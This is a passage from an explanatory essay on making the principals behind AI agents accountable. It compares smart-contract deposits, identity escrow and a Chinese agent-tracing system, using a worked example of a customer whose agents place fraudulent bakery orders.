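If the moderator makes a mistake, the user can start again with another endorsement or a CAPTCHA, but so can an abuser. In Mozilla's design, bad behaviour on one site reduces access to every site that shares its moderator. This makes the sanction stronger but also makes mistakes more harmful.

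### Deposits

None of these tools pays for the cakes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, describe a way to compensate people for damage that agents do, such as deleting too much of a database. Their system, Recourse, uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules:

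1. Before the agent acts, its operator locks up a deposit. The contract states what the agent may do, which losses the deposit covers, what counts as evidence, how to calculate the payout and when claims are due.
2. The agent's software produces a signed receipt for each action.
3. If something goes wrong, the operator's software first tries to repair the damage. A second receipt records the remaining loss.
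4. The victim files a claim and puts up a smaller bond. Anyone can dispute the claim for a limited time by putting up a bond too.
5. If nobody disputes a claim with good evidence, the contract pays it. Arbitrators decide disputed claims and those with weaker evidence.

The evidence must come from a source the operator doesn't control. A receipt can lead to automatic payment if the database company signed it or if anyone can check it against public data. A receipt signed only by the operator's software goes to arbitration.

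Wrong claims fail only if somebody disputes them. Suppose the claimant's bond is *b*, a challenger has to put up *γb*, and checking the claim costs *c*. A challenger who thinks the claim is false with probability *p* expects to gain *pb* − (1 − *p*)*γb* − *c*, so disputing it is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*γ* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *γ*)

If both bonds are $20 and checking costs $2, the challenger needs to be more than 55% sure that the claim is false. If checking costs $10, she needs to be more than 75% sure. Outsiders may therefore ignore small claims. Ana has more reason to check, because her own deposit is at stake.

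In simulated database failures, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. A trusted company holding the same deposits would have paid out the same amounts, so the blockchain matters only if the parties can't agree on whom to trust with the money.

The contract can pay the bakery without knowing Ana's name because it already holds her money. She could tie the deposit to her pseudonym, although paying it from her usual wallet might identify her. Recourse also lets a third party put up the deposit. An insurer could do this for Ana, but it would probably want to know who she is.

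Deposits suit losses that both sides can estimate in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because no repair or agreed payout can reliably limit the harm.

### Identity escrow

Under identity escrow, a customer stays anonymous to a bakery, but an authorized third party can find out who she is. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the idea. The bakery gets a guarantee that the third party can identify her, and the third party doesn't have to take part in ordinary transactions.

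One way to do this is for Ana's phone to encrypt her name so that only the third party can read it, and send the result to the bakery. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the encrypted name is the one the issuer verified. Without that proof, she could encrypt a false name.

Several trustees can share the power to decrypt, using the same geometry as rate-limiting nullifiers. If the key is where a line crosses the vertical axis, each of three trustees can be given a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can then draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't. Real systems can have each trustee do part of the decryption, so that nobody holds the whole key.

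The trustees might agree to open a credential only when a court orders it. The cryptography can require two trustees to cooperate, but it can't check whether the court order is genuine or the evidence is good. It also can't correct a wrong decision, because the people who have learned Ana's name can't unlearn it. The best protection is to hear her objections before opening the credential, which the trustees could do by contacting her agent.

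#### China's national system

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that splits this power between two government bodies. The paper was written by people who built the system and work for its operators. It appeared before a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no data from actual use.

A person first proves her identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center a reference number for her but not her name, and the Center links that number to her agents' keys. An agent can then show a website that it has a verified principal without revealing who that principal is.

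To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the Center to provide the reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Stealing one body's records isn't enough to connect an agent to a name. However, only law and policy prevent an improper trace, because the system has no technical way to refuse one. The person behind the agent doesn't receive notice during legal proceedings, and a victim can't learn that person's name without starting a legal process.

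The system doesn't let websites cap each principal's influence. One identity check lets a person link any number of agents, and websites can't see which agents share a principal. Ana's 500 agents could look like 500 people to the city, even though the state could trace all of them to her. If a website bans one of her agents, she may soon return with another.

At the formal request of an authorized agency, the Center can use a person's reference number to block all of her agents. According to He and colleagues, it isn't settled which agencies qualify or how she could appeal. This power resembles a state's power to revoke the identity behind a personhood credential, but it applies directly to her agents.

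### A $5,000 loss against a $200 deposit

Blocking Ana recovers nothing for the bakery. If she had ordered a few cakes at a time, the bakery could have limited its loss by blocking her after the first ones went uncollected, but it can't do that if all 50 orders arrive in one afternoon.

Taking the deposit gives the bakery $200 and leaves it $4,800 short. It also barely deters someone with a strong motive. A rival bakery that gained $1,000 from the disruption would still be $800 ahead after losing the deposit.

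The bakery could have avoided the shortfall by following a rule in Recourse to accept a new action only if the deposit covers that action's maximum payout plus all payouts that might still be due on earlier actions. With $200, Ana could have had only two cakes on order at once. If she hadn't collected them, her deposit would have covered the whole loss. But an honest customer who wanted 50 cakes for a wedding would have to deposit $5,000.

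With escrow, the bakery could take the $200 and sue for the rest. Suppose the case costs $1,500 and has a 50% chance of recovering the full $4,800. The bakery's expected gain is 0.5 × $4,800 − $1,500 = $900. At the same cost and odds, a case is worth bringing only if the shortfall is above $3,000, so escrow is little help to victims of small losses.

Escrow may also identify the wrong person. If Ana rented Carla's credential, the trustees will correctly decrypt Carla's name, but Carla may not have $4,800 or know who hired her. He et al. call people in Carla's position straw principals and expect their system to attract them, as real-name systems have.

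### Should anyone be able to open a credential?

He and colleagues argue that when an agent causes serious harm, someone must be reachable. Monitoring agents doesn't give a victim anyone to sue, a bad reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and preventive controls sometimes fail. In their view, a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent to its principal gives its users immunity. Zagarella similarly allows authorized parties to learn who is behind an agent. The limits of deposits support this argument, since an agent that publishes a hospital's patient records can do far more harm than any reasonable deposit would cover.

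Critics reply that someone will eventually abuse any power to open credentials, or that a government will demand it. Abelson and colleagues object to giving authorities special access to encrypted data because it creates an attractive target for thieves, adds complexity that can introduce security flaws, and sets a precedent for more access. In response, He and colleagues argue that splitting the records makes them less useful to thieves and that their design adds little new cryptography, but they concede that it doesn't answer the objection about precedent.

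They also concede that the Chinese state can compel both bodies. A rule that at first allows tracing only for serious crimes could later expand to minor offences or routine surveillance. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because each body keeps its own log and nobody can currently combine them. An auditor who could combine the logs could also identify people, which would weaken the separation that protects those people.

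Requiring several trustees to decrypt a name is stronger protection, as He and colleagues acknowledge. But if all the trustees are in one country, its government may be able to compel enough of them. Trustees in different countries would be harder to compel, though a bakery with a legitimate claim would also find it harder to compel them.

He and colleagues conclude that escrow is defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities. They don't say whether China meets this condition. The condition is demanding because it has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the encrypted names, including under later governments.

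The case for escrow is therefore strongest when one agent can cause great harm, and weakest for a vote. One extra ballot does little damage, and the city can reject it without knowing the voter's name, whereas the power to open ballots could frighten residents even if nobody ever used it. The bakery could let customers choose between a full deposit and an escrowed name for large orders, and require neither for small ones.

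The table compares the main kinds of evidence separately, but a site can combine them. For example, it can add a nullifier to an escrowed credential to get a cap. The caps assume that the issuer enrols each principal only once.

| Evidence | Cap on each principal | Privacy | Can it make her stop? | Can it make her pay? | Can it identify her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator signature | None | Good towards the site; the operator may see everything | Only with the operator's help, or by blocking its other users too | Only through the operator | Only if the operator knows who she is |
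| Named delegation token | Strong, if the site counts people | Poor | Yes | Yes, through a court | Yes |
| Per-context pseudonym | Strong | Good; a site can link her uses within one epoch | Yes, until the epoch ends | Up to her deposit | No |
| Anonymous tokens | Good, but the limit may cover many sites at once | Very good | Barely; the issuer can refuse a refill but can't see the misuse | Only if each token has a deposit behind it | No |
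| Escrowed credential | None without a nullifier | Good towards sites; depends on the trustees and the state | Yes, if someone can revoke it | Up to her deposit, or through a court once opened | Yes, but it may identify a straw principal |
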